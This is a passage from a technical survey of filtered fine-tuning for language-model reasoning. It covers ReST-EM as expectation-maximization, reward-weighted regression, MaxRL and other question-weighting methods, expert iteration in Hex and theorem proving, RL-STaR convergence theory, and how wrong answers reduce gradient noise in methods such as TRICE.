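ReST-EM is named after a third description of the same round, *expectation-maximization*, which fits a model when part of each example is missing. Here the missing part is the rationale between the question and the right answer. The expectation step finds how probable each rationale is, given the right answer. The maximization step refits the model to rationales in proportion to those probabilities.

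Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, give the full derivation. It rests on an inequality that holds for any distribution q over the correct responses:

log p ≥ sum over correct y of q(y) × log[π(y | x) / q(y)].

The expectation step sets q to the current model's target π₊, which makes the two sides equal. The maximization step then holds q fixed and changes the model to raise the right-hand side, which is the same as raising the log-likelihood of correct samples. Since log p can't be lower than the right-hand side, it must rise too.

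The toy case shows the bound at work. With q fixed at 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B, suppose an incomplete round of training doubles A to 0.40 and leaves B at 0.05. The right-hand side is then

0.80 × log(0.40/0.80) + 0.20 × log(0.05/0.20) = −0.83,

which guarantees a pass rate of at least 0.435. The actual pass rate is 0.45, up from 0.25.

No program can compute q by listing every possible rationale. Rejection sampling avoids this by having the model write a rationale and accepting it with the probability that it leads to the right answer. A finished rationale usually determines the answer, so this amounts to keeping the samples that pass the checker.

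Common practice meets this standard only roughly. Yao and colleagues object to drawing the same number of samples for every question, which causes the tilt towards easy ones. They also object to STaR's greedy decoding, which does not sample from the required distribution. Generating answers with hints does not sample from it either, and in the researchers' preliminary trials models often wrote faulty reasoning and then gave the supplied answer.

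GVM-RAFT sets the number of samples for each question based on that question's acceptance rate and gradient size. On mathematical reasoning, it converged two to four times as fast as RAFT with the same number of samples for every question, and reached higher final accuracy.

### Reward-weighted regression

The connection with expectation-maximization predates language models. Dayan and Hinton (1997) treated rewards as if they were probabilities in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner refits itself to its own actions, weighting each by the reward it earned. Peters and Schaal (2007) developed this into *reward-weighted regression* for controlling robots. Filtered fine-tuning applies the same update to text, with a reward of either 0 or 1.

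An exact round of reward-weighted regression multiplies the old probability of each response by its weight, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Many later algorithms use exponential weights, exp(r/β), where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A wrong sample, with reward 0, then has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the model still imitates wrong samples a little. At β = 1, a correct sample counts only 2.7 times as much as a wrong one.

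| Weights in one exact round | A | B | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Exponential, β = 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Repeating the rounds closes the gap, because at β = 1 each exact round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. Three rounds bring the pass rate to 0.87. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the exponential target approaches the 0/1 filter as β shrinks to zero. That target is also the ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. Filtering is therefore the limiting case, in which the developer accepts however much change from the original model is needed to make the answers correct.

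Exponential weights are more natural for graded rewards, which have no obvious cut-off. Imposing a cut-off can backfire, as Russo shows with a simulated choice among 100 options. Ninety-nine of them give an average reward of 0.5, with outcomes bunched near 0 and 1, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Raising the threshold for success improves the result at first, because the reliable option clears it far more often than the others. Once the threshold is too high for the reliable option to reach, the result gets worse, because only the erratic options ever score that high. The same could happen with ReST's rising thresholds wherever a score depends partly on luck.

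### Why one round does not finish the job

If one exact round raises the pass rate to 1 on every training question, the objective cannot explain why real runs fall far short of that. STaR, for example, solved only 28.2% of the GSM8K training questions. The shortfall must come from differences between actual training and the exact round.

One difference is the number of samples. A set of eight attempts at the percentage question will include no B about two-thirds of the time. When A is the only correct response in the file, a perfect fit gives A all the probability and loses the four-to-one ratio.

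The model can also fall short of the ideal because it doesn't fit the filtered data exactly. A network uses the same parameters for every question, so it can't set each question's distribution separately, and developers stop training early to avoid overfitting. Russo shows that, for text generation, the success rate falls short of the ideal by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which the fine-tuning loss exceeds its minimum. In the toy model that gave A 0.60 and B 0.15, Δ is 0.29, so the bound is 0.38. The actual shortfall is 0.25.

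The filtered loss probably differs most from the developer's goal on new questions. The developer cares about these, but the loss is defined only for questions in the training set. The loss was therefore working as designed when ReST-EM's second round on APPS raised training accuracy and lowered test accuracy.

The guarantee of a perfect pass rate also requires that the response alone determine whether the attempt succeeds. This holds for an arithmetic question with a fixed answer key, but an agent may succeed or fail partly by luck, for example when a website is down. Russo gives an example with two actions, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A learner that picks each equally often and then imitates its successes will choose the better action 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the possible gain.

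Repeating the rounds helps here too, but slowly. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of decision problems, repeated rounds converge to the best policy among those that use only actions the initial policy already takes. In Russo's example, the learner would need about 230 exact rounds to choose the better action 99% of the time.

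### Experiments with question weights

MaxRL tests whether the choice of question weights matters in practice. Unlike a pure filter, its working algorithm also uses incorrect samples. It weights each sample's gradient by (r − m)/m, where r is the sample's reward and m is the average reward among the question's samples. For the hard question with one success in ten, the correct sample has weight +9 and each of the nine failures has weight −1. For the easy question with nine successes in ten, each correct sample has weight +0.11 and the single failure has weight −1.

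The failures therefore lower probabilities. Subtracting the baseline m reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient nearly unchanged. Because the algorithm skips questions with no correct sample, it optimises the objective for N − 1 samples instead of N, which lowers the hard question's weight from 6.5 to 6.1.

The main competing methods also subtract a baseline. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, while RLOO, another policy-gradient method, does not. The experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* are therefore a fair test of question weighting, but they do not compare keeping failures with discarding them.

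The cleanest experiment uses image classification, where a "response" is a single label and the gradient of log p can be computed exactly. A newly initialized network chooses the right label among 1,000 about 0.1% of the time. REINFORCE with a baseline made almost no progress. GRPO improved, but less than MaxRL. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL nearly matched exact log-likelihood training.

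The next experiments trained a 3-million-parameter model on a million different mazes. MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. A longer maze run and a GSM8K run with a 360-million-parameter language model also included PKPO, the method from *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, set to maximize pass@16 directly.

| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@16 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@16 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
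|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 29.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 76.7 | 30.7 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 33.2 | 60.3 | 83.4 |

PKPO was built to maximize pass@16, but MaxRL achieved a higher pass@16. MaxRL also achieved a higher pass@1 than RLOO, which targets pass@1. Following the gradient of a measure is evidently not always the best way to raise it within a limited run. On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-sample accuracy after about ten passes through the data. MaxRL started more slowly, overtook them at around 30 passes and was still improving at 50.

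The advantage was smaller on larger models. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or slightly exceeded GRPO with one attempt per question, and its lead grew with more attempts. Given 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition, the larger model solved 27 after MaxRL training and 23 after GRPO, the same number as before training.

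Weighting by 1/(2√p), halfway between expected reward and log p, also did worse than MaxRL on mazes and GSM8K. So did weighting by p(1 − p), which favours questions of medium difficulty. In these experiments, giving hard questions more weight helped, at least up to a weighting of 1/p.

Part of the effect may come from larger steps. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, warns that changing the weights also changes the size of each update, so a comparison at one learning rate can't separate the two effects. In the Qwen3 runs, MaxRL and GRPO shared a learning rate, and MaxRL produced larger gradients. This objection applies less to the image experiment, because the researchers tried eight learning rates and found that the same one generally worked well for every method.

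Two further papers from September 2026 extend MaxRL. MaxRL aims to weight questions by 1/p, but a finite number of samples produces smaller weights, and *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortfall. With ten samples each, the easy question receives almost all of its log p gradient and the hard one only 61%. SERA redistributes the samples to even this out. For these two questions, its formula assigns about two of the 20 samples to the easy one and 18 to the hard one, and each then receives between 83% and 90% of its full gradient.

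On image classification, SERA's updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the exact gradient, compared with 0.43 for MaxRL's. With the same number of training samples, SERA raised the 360-million-parameter model's pass@256 on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the test set, by 5.1 percentage points.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the objective to graded rewards. TailRL maximizes the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. With 0/1 rewards, exceeding any of these thresholds means getting a reward of 1, so the method reduces to MaxRL. On mazes, TailRL could learn from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods based on expected reward failed. Averaging over thresholds also avoids having to pick one, the step that caused trouble in Russo's simulation.

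### Whether the logarithm is the right choice

Davis and Recht doubt that there is any principled reason to prefer log p. Expected reward, log p and the GRPO objective, which is close to the arcsine of √p, all increase with the pass rate p. A sufficiently flexible model maximises all three by answering every training question correctly every time. For a single question, maximising any of them is the same problem. With several questions, the choice of objective affects the path training takes, and its practical effect is hard to predict. Davis and Recht compare this to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one varies with the task, and see no reason to favour any rescaling over p itself.

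*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues the opposing case by analogy with ordinary supervised learning, where maximizing the log-likelihood of the right label is standard. If the final answer "12" is the label for the percentage question, then p is the probability of that label, and training a classifier would maximize log p.

The two positions differ over what counts as the data. Davis and Recht consider whole responses, many of which can be correct, and accept the likelihood interpretation only when there is a single correct one. Arithmetic problems meet that condition if the final answer is treated as the label, but programs, proofs and mazes with several valid routes do not, because they have no single answer to use as the label. MaxRL's large gains on mazes therefore support the 1/p weights as a practical choice, but the likelihood argument can't explain those gains.

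Zheng treats the weighting as tunable. In the RL2ML family the weight is p raised to the power −γ, so γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives log p, and larger values favour hard questions even more. For a question with p = 0.1, the weight is 3.2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 1 and 100 at γ = 2. His theoretical analysis implies that the best γ depends on the measure the developer wants to improve, how readily each question's pass rate responds to training, and how noisy the gradient is. Values above 1 amplify the noisiest updates, which come from questions with only one or two correct samples.

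## How the method resembles expert iteration

Expert iteration trains a fast model to imitate a slower, stronger procedure, called the expert, that uses the model. As the model improves, so does the expert, which can then produce better training examples. Filtered fine-tuning follows the same loop, but its expert samples repeatedly from the model and uses a checker to select correct answers. This expert is weaker than the one in the original method, which searched ahead move by move, and it produces less detailed training targets.

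### An apprentice and an expert

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Their *apprentice* is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. Their *expert* combines the apprentice with a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game before choosing. Each round has four steps:

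1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and works out what to play.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices by supervised learning.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

The search simulates 10,000 continuations from each position. At every point in the tree, a simulation takes the move a with the highest score

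r(a)/n(a) + c × √(log n / n(a)) + w × π(a)/(n(a) + 1),

where n counts the simulations that have reached this point, n(a) counts those that then tried a, r(a) is the total reward they earned, π(a) is the apprentice's probability for the move, and c and w are constants. The first term favours moves that have done well, the second favours moves that few simulations have tried, and the third favours moves the apprentice rates highly. The third term shrinks as n(a) grows, so the search starts from the apprentice's judgement but can overrule it.

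Search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against plain search, whereas doubling the number of simulations gave plain search a win rate of only 56%. Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned faster than a version of REINFORCE and produced stronger players. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, an earlier tournament champion, in 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used an independently developed version of expert iteration with about 100,000 times as much training computation.

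Anthony and colleagues name two factors that control how fast the apprentice learns. The first is how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice, which limits how much the apprentice can improve in one round. The second is how closely the new apprentice matches the expert after training.

### Sampling as the expert

The parts of expert iteration correspond to parts of filtered fine-tuning as follows:

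| Part | Hex | Filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | network that picks a move at once | model that writes one sample |
| Expert | apprentice plus tree search | model plus N samples plus checker |
| Imitation | training on the expert's moves | fine-tuning on the correct samples |
| Stronger expert | new network guides the search | new model writes the samples |

In the four-answer example, the apprentice succeeds 25% of the time. An expert that draws eight samples from it and keeps a correct one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. If a round of training raises the apprentice's pass rate to 45%, the expert succeeds 99% of the time with the same checker and number of samples.

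The gap between the expert and the apprentice depends heavily on the question. With eight samples, it is widest at a pass rate of about 0.26, close to the pass rate in the example. On easy questions the gap is small because the apprentice is usually right already. On very hard questions the expert is nearly as weak as the apprentice, because eight samples can multiply the success rate by at most eight.

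Tree search depends less than independent sampling on what the apprentice already does. The Hex search tries every move from the current position at least once, even if the apprentice gives it almost no probability, and later simulations concentrate on the moves that did well in earlier ones. Independent samples can't build on each other this way, so a hundred failed attempts at a question don't make the next one more likely to succeed.

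In filtered fine-tuning for question answering, the sampled expert also needs an answer key. That key normally exists only for the training questions, so only the apprentice can take the test. In Hex, by contrast, the expert could play in a match, and it was this guided search that beat MoHex.

STaR is an extreme case because it takes a single greedy sample. Without hints, its expert gives the same answers as the apprentice, with the wrong ones filtered out, so it is no better than the apprentice on any individual question. Rationalization restores the expert's advantage by adding hints, which partly serve the purpose of search in Hex.

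Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR and compare the answer filter to expert feedback. They also point out that their "expert" is fixed and that they train no separate *value function*, a model that predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Whether the expert is fixed depends on what counts as the expert. The answer key never changes, but the model writing the samples does, so the combination of the two improves from round to round. The lack of a value function is a more substantial difference. Anthony and colleagues found that adding a value network made both the expert and the apprentice much stronger, because the search could judge a position without playing the game to the end. A filter that examines only finished samples can't judge an attempt partway through.

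### One verdict instead of many

The Hex search also gives the apprentice more information per example. Suppose 5,500 of the 10,000 simulations try move X first, 4,000 try Y and 500 try Z. The training target is then 0.55 for X, 0.40 for Y and 0.05 for Z. It records that X and Y are nearly as good as each other and that Z is bad, although the expert would play only X. The loss for the position is

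−[0.55 × log π(X) + 0.40 × log π(Y) + 0.05 × log π(Z)],

so confusing X with Y costs little and choosing Z costs a lot.

Anthony and colleagues compared these graded targets with targets that recorded only the chosen move. The two networks mispredicted the expert's move at similar rates, 47.7% with graded targets and 47.0% with chosen moves. But the network trained on graded targets was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, a moderate advantage that corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other.

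Filtered fine-tuning is closer to the chosen-move version of expert iteration. It treats every token of a correct sample as the right choice, including any detours or mistakes. A failed sample provides no training target, so the model never learns where it went wrong. Collecting many correct samples produces a distribution over responses, but the proportions reflect how often the model wrote each one, whereas a search gives more simulations to moves that lead to better results.

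One way to restore the grading is to use an outside expert. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on poker and other games for which solver programs give a probability for every action. The model writes eight rationales for the solver's strategy, and the researchers train it on up to two that most increase the probability it assigns to that strategy. They call this a graded version of the expert-iteration signal. Their baseline samples eight ordinary attempts and keeps the two whose strategies are closest to the solver's. On the larger games, LeAct came five times closer to the solver than the strongest expert-iteration baseline.

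That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because the baseline also ranks its attempts by a graded score. LeAct differs from the baseline mainly in that it writes rationales with the solver's strategy as a hint and trains on that strategy instead of the model's own. The solver doesn't improve along with the model, so LeAct lacks the step that distinguishes expert iteration from ordinary imitation.

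### When the loop improves reasoning

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives mathematical conditions under which a STaR-like loop without hints gets started and keeps improving. It models reasoning as a chain of N steps. At each step the model moves to one of M possible states, exactly one of which is right. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures the model's accuracy at that step. The model picks the right state with probability (1 + (M − 1)δ)/M and each wrong one with probability (1 − δ)/M, so it guesses at random when δ = 0 and approaches perfect accuracy as δ approaches 1.

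The smallest case has two steps with two states each. If each step is right with probability 0.6 (δ = 0.2), the chain ends in the right answer when both steps are right (probability 0.36) or when two errors cancel (probability 0.16), so the pass rate is 0.52. Among the chains that pass, each step is right with probability 0.36/0.52 ≈ 0.69. Training on these chains therefore raises the accuracy of each step from 0.60 to 0.69, although the checker never examines individual steps.

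| Rounds completed | Probability that a step is right | Pass rate | Correct answers reached by two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.2% |

In this case, each round squares the ratio of right steps to wrong ones. The ratio starts at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and becomes 2.25, then about 5, then about 26. A ratio of exactly 1 stays at 1, so a model that guesses at random never improves.

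The main theorem covers any number of steps and states, and distinguishes three starting points:

- If the model does better than chance at every step, every step improves in every round.
- If it is at chance on exactly one step, the first round improves that step and leaves the others unchanged. After that, all of them improve.
- If it is at chance on two or more steps, nothing ever changes.

In the first two cases, the pass rate approaches 1 and faulty chains disappear from the training data. In the third, a correct final answer gives no information about any individual step, because the other random step could have compensated for whatever happened there.

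These results assume that each step depends only on the previous state (the *Markov* assumption). In adding 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, for example, a model that has reached 6 + 4 would produce its next step based on 6 + 4 alone, without the original sum. A real language model's next step can also depend on the original sum, and Chang and colleagues show that this changes the outcome. Suppose the second step in the small case can also depend on the question. In the filtered data, the right answer follows every question, whatever the intermediate state, so exact training makes the second step always right, even after a wrong first step. The pass rate reaches 1 in a single round, and the faulty chains remain in the training data permanently.

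This agrees with the exact round in the previous section, which removes wrong answers but preserves the proportions of the rationales that led to right ones. Filtering alone improves answers, but it improves reasoning only if the model can't easily reach a right answer from a wrong step. Chang and colleagues argue that real models approximate the Markov property because each reasoning step relies mostly on recent ones. That is plausible for long calculations, but less so for questions whose answer the model can guess directly.

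The theorems also assume that training fits the filtered data exactly, that errors are spread evenly over the wrong states, and that all chains have the same number of steps. The experiments met many of these assumptions by design. The researchers reinitialized GPT-2 and two other small models, trained them on noisy chains to set their starting accuracy, and let them see only the previous step. On tasks such as converting numbers to binary, the pass rates roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster, because the trained models put extra probability on the most common steps. When two steps started at chance, the remaining steps improved, contrary to the theorem, but the pass rate did not come near its maximum.

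For real models, the starting condition is too easy to meet. A model that can write any text has so many possible next steps that almost any useful knowledge puts it above chance. But the theorems allow as many samples as necessary, and a developer can draw only a limited number, so a model slightly above chance at every step of a long solution may meet the condition and still produce no correct samples.

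### Theorem proving

With language models, expert iteration has been used longest in formal mathematics, where a program checks every step of a proof. In Lean, the most common such program in this work, a proof is a sequence of *tactics*, commands that each replace the current goal with simpler ones or finish it. An accepted proof can't contain two errors that cancel out. Lean also needs no answer key, so the expert can work on new problems, as it can in Hex.

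In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) used a 774-million-parameter model to propose tactics and estimate how long a proof each goal needs. Their search expanded up to 512 goals, starting with the most promising, with eight proposed tactics for each. In each round, they searched for proofs of about 25,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library, then retrained the original model on human-written proof steps and the distinct steps collected in all rounds so far.

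Over eight rounds, the share of held-out library theorems that a single search could prove rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The average length of the model's proofs, on the training theorems it could prove, fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0. With the same amount of computation, alternating search with retraining proved more theorems than search alone.

A second experiment tested whether the loop could progress to harder problems. The researchers generated 5,600 inequalities without proofs, at seven levels of difficulty, and added 100 easy ones with proofs. Search without retraining solved none of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, while expert iteration solved six. The number is small, but it is direct evidence that training on solved problems can help a model solve ones it previously could not. The result also depended on having a range of difficulty, since a set of only the hardest problems would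 have given the loop no solutions to train on.

Later systems run the same loop on a much larger scale. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) presents BFS-Prover-V2 and describes its training as a variant of the AlphaZero algorithm. The system attempts about 3 million problems and performs roughly 10 million tree searches per round. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a much smaller prover that learns from its own successful proofs, and its data and code are public. During training, it samples theorems at the edge of its ability more often than those it always proves or has never proved.

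Polu and colleagues' model solved 36.6% of the competition problems in the miniF2F test set with 64 attempts at each, while NanoProof solves 50.8% with 16. Kripner and Straka list 86.1% for the larger BFS-Prover-V2 model, or 95.1% when it uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner. The best score they list is 99.6%, for Seed-Prover, which writes out proofs as text instead of searching a tree of goals. Goedel-Prover-V2 also writes proofs as text and scores 88.1%. These results show that provers can score highly without tree search, but they don't settle whether tree search is worth its complexity, because the systems differ in size, training data and computation.

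The term "expert iteration" has broadened since 2017. Polu and colleagues define it as repeatedly training a model on its own earlier attempts. *Prover Agent* (2025) applies the term to Goedel-Prover-V2's training, in which Lean checks finished proofs but does not guide a search. Filtered fine-tuning is expert iteration in this broader sense, though in the 2017 sense it is a version with a weak expert.

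Provers also learn from failures, which a plain filter discards. Polu and colleagues' searches leave many goals unproved even when the overall proof succeeds. These goals serve as negative examples for estimating proof length, but the model learns tactics only from successful proofs. *BFS-Prover* (2025), the predecessor of BFS-Prover-V2, goes further by training the model to prefer successful tactics over ones that Lean rejects. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) points out that Lean can confirm individual tactics even in a proof that fails as a whole. A valid tactic isn't necessarily useful, so these checks give a cruder signal than the results of a search.

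### Expert iteration without tree search

A recent experiment outside language modelling comes closer to filtered fine-tuning, because its expert is just repeated sampling with a checker. *HexIt* (Narayanan and Persson, 2026) trains a small network to divide solid shapes into well-formed six-sided blocks, which engineers use in physical simulations. The network makes one cut or insertion at a time, and a program accepts or rejects the finished division. The median solved test shape takes 153 decisions, and random choices never succeed.

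The network first learns to imitate divisions of 22,465 shapes for which the researchers could construct a solution. Expert iteration then extends this to shapes with edges and corners cut off at an angle, where such constructions often fail. In each round, the network attempts each unsolved shape in a fixed set of 12,000, starting over after every failure, until it succeeds or has used 6,000 moves. An archive keeps up to two of the best solutions for each shape. The network then trains on the archive and the original examples. Because many moves can happen in any order, training counts every remaining move in a solution as correct, not just the next one.

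The gains were largest where the starting network was weakest. On large shapes with cut edges, pass@20 rose from 20.3% to 35.5%, averaged over two training runs. On small ones it rose from 91.5% to 94.4%, and on shapes without angled cuts it stayed above 99%.

A control run suggests that new solutions caused the improvement, rather than extra training. It continued from the first round with as many updates as the main run, but added nothing to the archive. Its validation score, the average pass@20 on two sets of shapes, rose from 53.3% to 54.0%, while the main run reached 57.4%. The researchers ran this control only once, and the difference between the final scores was not quite statistically significant.

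Narayanan and Persson also tried policy-gradient methods from the same starting network. They trained for three rounds on 64 small shapes, with 16 attempts per shape in each round. They ran PPO and GRPO with and without a KL limit, which stops a round's updates once the network has changed too much. They ran VinePPO, which estimates the value of intermediate states by completing the attempt several times, only with the limit. A fourth method, POPO, trains only on successful attempts.

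| Method | Pass rate on the 64 training shapes | pass@20 on validation shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 31.3% | 94.4% |
| POPO, likelier successes weighted more | 38.8% | 90.6% |
| POPO, successes weighted equally | 31.1% | 94.3% |
| PPO with KL limit | 16.6% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with KL limit | 18.1% | 86.3% |
| VinePPO with KL limit | 10.0% | 79.8% |
| PPO without limit | 0.6% | not measured |
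| GRPO without limit | 0.4% | not measured |

Every policy-gradient method made the network worse, even on the shapes it trained on. But the researchers took the settings from an earlier pilot and did not tune them for this comparison. In every round, the KL limit stopped training after 20 of the 1,000 planned updates, the earliest point at which it could end training. By then the network had changed about two to four times as much as the limit allowed. Smaller steps might have avoided much of the damage.

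The methods also used different rewards. The policy-gradient methods received a score after every move for how regular the shape had become, but a good division often requires making the shape less regular along the way. Expert iteration used only the final outcome. The policy-gradient methods' poor results may therefore reflect a misleading reward as much as any difficulty in learning from failures.

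The researchers also did not run expert iteration itself on the 64 shapes. The closest substitute, POPO, did not improve validation performance either. The full-scale runs show that imitating accepted attempts can work on long tasks where success is rare, but they used thousands of shapes and up to five rounds. The policy-gradient methods remain untested at that scale with tuned settings and a plain right-or-wrong reward.

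## What wrong answers would add to the update

When a model trains on one question and draws new samples after every step, discarding the wrong answers doesn't change the average direction of the update. Raising the probability of correct answers already lowers that of wrong ones, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Including wrong answers can still reduce the noise in each update, change which responses a single step affects, and supply a gradient when every attempt at a question fails. If training reuses old samples, including wrong answers also changes the result of training, and lowering their probability can ruin the model.

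### Why successes are enough on average

However the parameters change, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Since ∇π(y | x) = π(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x),

sum over all y of π(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x) = sum over all y of ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The sum on the left is the average of ∇log π(y | x) over the model's own samples. In the four-answer example, the gradient with respect to A's score is 0.80 when the sample is A and −0.20 otherwise, so the average is 0.20 × 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.

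Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, split this sum into correct and wrong samples. If g₊ is the average gradient over correct samples and g₋ the average over wrong ones, then

p × g₊ + (1 − p) × g₋ = 0, so g₋ = −[p / (1 − p)] × g₊.

In the example, g₊ is (0.60, 0.15, −0.50, −0.25) and g₋ is (−0.20, −0.05, 0.17, 0.08), which points in exactly the opposite direction and is a third as long. Making wrong answers less likely therefore moves the model, on average, in the same direction as making correct answers more likely.

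If each success has weight b and each failure has weight a, the successes contribute b × ∇p to the average update and the failures contribute −a × ∇p, for a total of (b − a) × ∇p. Davis and Recht show that only the difference between the weights matters in expectation. Weights of 1 and 0 give the same average update as weights of 0 and −1. Weights of 1 and −1 double that update, which a smaller learning rate can undo.

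Subtracting a baseline from every reward lowers both weights by the same amount, so it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sample it is subtracted from. The mean reward of a group of N samples depends slightly on each sample, because it includes that sample's reward. Using it as the baseline shrinks the average update to (N − 1)/N of the size it would have without a baseline, or seven-eighths for eight samples, but doesn't change its direction.

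### Baselines and noise

Training estimates the average gradient from a few samples, and including wrong answers improves the estimate. The table gives the one-sample estimate of the gradient for A's score, first with the filter and then with the pass rate, 0.25, as a baseline.

| Sample | Probability | Filter | Baseline of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
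| C or D | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Variance | | 0.1075 | 0.0525 |

The variances are

0.20 × 0.80² + 0.05 × 0.20² − 0.15² = 0.1075,

0.20 × 0.60² + 0.05 × 0.15² + 0.75 × 0.05² − 0.15² = 0.0525.

With the filter, three in four samples contribute nothing and the rest contribute large steps. The baseline makes the step from each success smaller and adds a small step toward A from each failure. Estimating this gradient equally well with the filter would take about twice as many samples.

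The variance of the whole update, summed over all four scores, falls by less, from 0.210 to 0.124. Training on failures alone, with weights of 0 and −1, raises it to 0.348, because the scores of C and D vary widely depending on which one is sampled. Phan and colleagues show that estimates based only on failures are usually very noisy when the pass rate is low and become accurate as it approaches 1.

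MaxRL averages over the correct samples, and the number of correct samples is random, so the usual proof that a baseline is harmless doesn't apply. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* measured the variance and found that subtracting the baseline still generally reduced it, especially with few samples per question.

### TRICE

Phan and colleagues used failures this way in a STaR-like method called TRICE, which maximizes log p. It keeps one correct rationale per question in memory, and each training step works as follows:

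1. For every question in the batch, the current model writes a new rationale.
2. If the new rationale leads to the right answer, it replaces the one in memory.
3. The update raises the log-probability of the rationale in memory, with weight 1.
4. The update lowers the log-probability of the new rationale, right or wrong, with weight β.

β is the share of new rationales for the other questions in the batch that were correct. Leaving out the question itself keeps β independent of the sample it multiplies. By the zero-mean identity, step 4 then changes the noise in the update but not its average.

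When the new rationale is correct, steps 3 and 4 apply to the same text, so its net weight is 1 − β. When it is wrong, the update makes the remembered rationale more likely and the new one less likely. If β matches the pass rate, failures have little weight early in training, when they are common and uninformative, and more weight later.

In the four-answer example, the average over correct samples has a variance of 0.16 for A's score when it uses one correct sample. This variance stays the same however accurate the model becomes, because training keeps alternating between A and B. With step 4, the variance is 0.15 at a pass rate of 0.25. If A stays four times as likely as B, it falls to 0.064 at a pass rate of 0.90 and 0.008 at 0.99. Phan and colleagues prove that, in general, the noise vanishes as accuracy approaches 100%.

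The memory also lets a question contribute when its newest sample is wrong. Questions the model has never solved still contribute nothing. On hard questions the remembered rationale may be out of date, because the model replaces it only once every 1/p attempts on average.

The experiments used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, and trained only a set of input vectors placed before the prompt. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, most of which had 150 training questions in these experiments.

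| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling, four samples per question | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without step 4 | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE with step 4 | 72.8% | 74.7% |

The last two rows are the useful comparison because both versions have the same average update, but only one uses failures to reduce its noise. Using failures raised average accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard by 5 points. Accuracy rose on 18 tasks and fell on seven, but one task's rise from 51% to 99% accounts for more than a third of the average gain. On GSM8K the gain was 1.9 points, and rejection sampling beat both versions although it discards failures. Reducing noise evidently helps, but other differences between methods can matter more.

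### What a single sample does

Two updates with the same average can differ greatly from step to step. The next table shows how one sample changes the four scores, with a learning rate of 1.

| Sample and reward | A | B | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 1 | +0.80 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| C, reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, reward −1 | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Both A with reward 1 and C with reward −1 | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |

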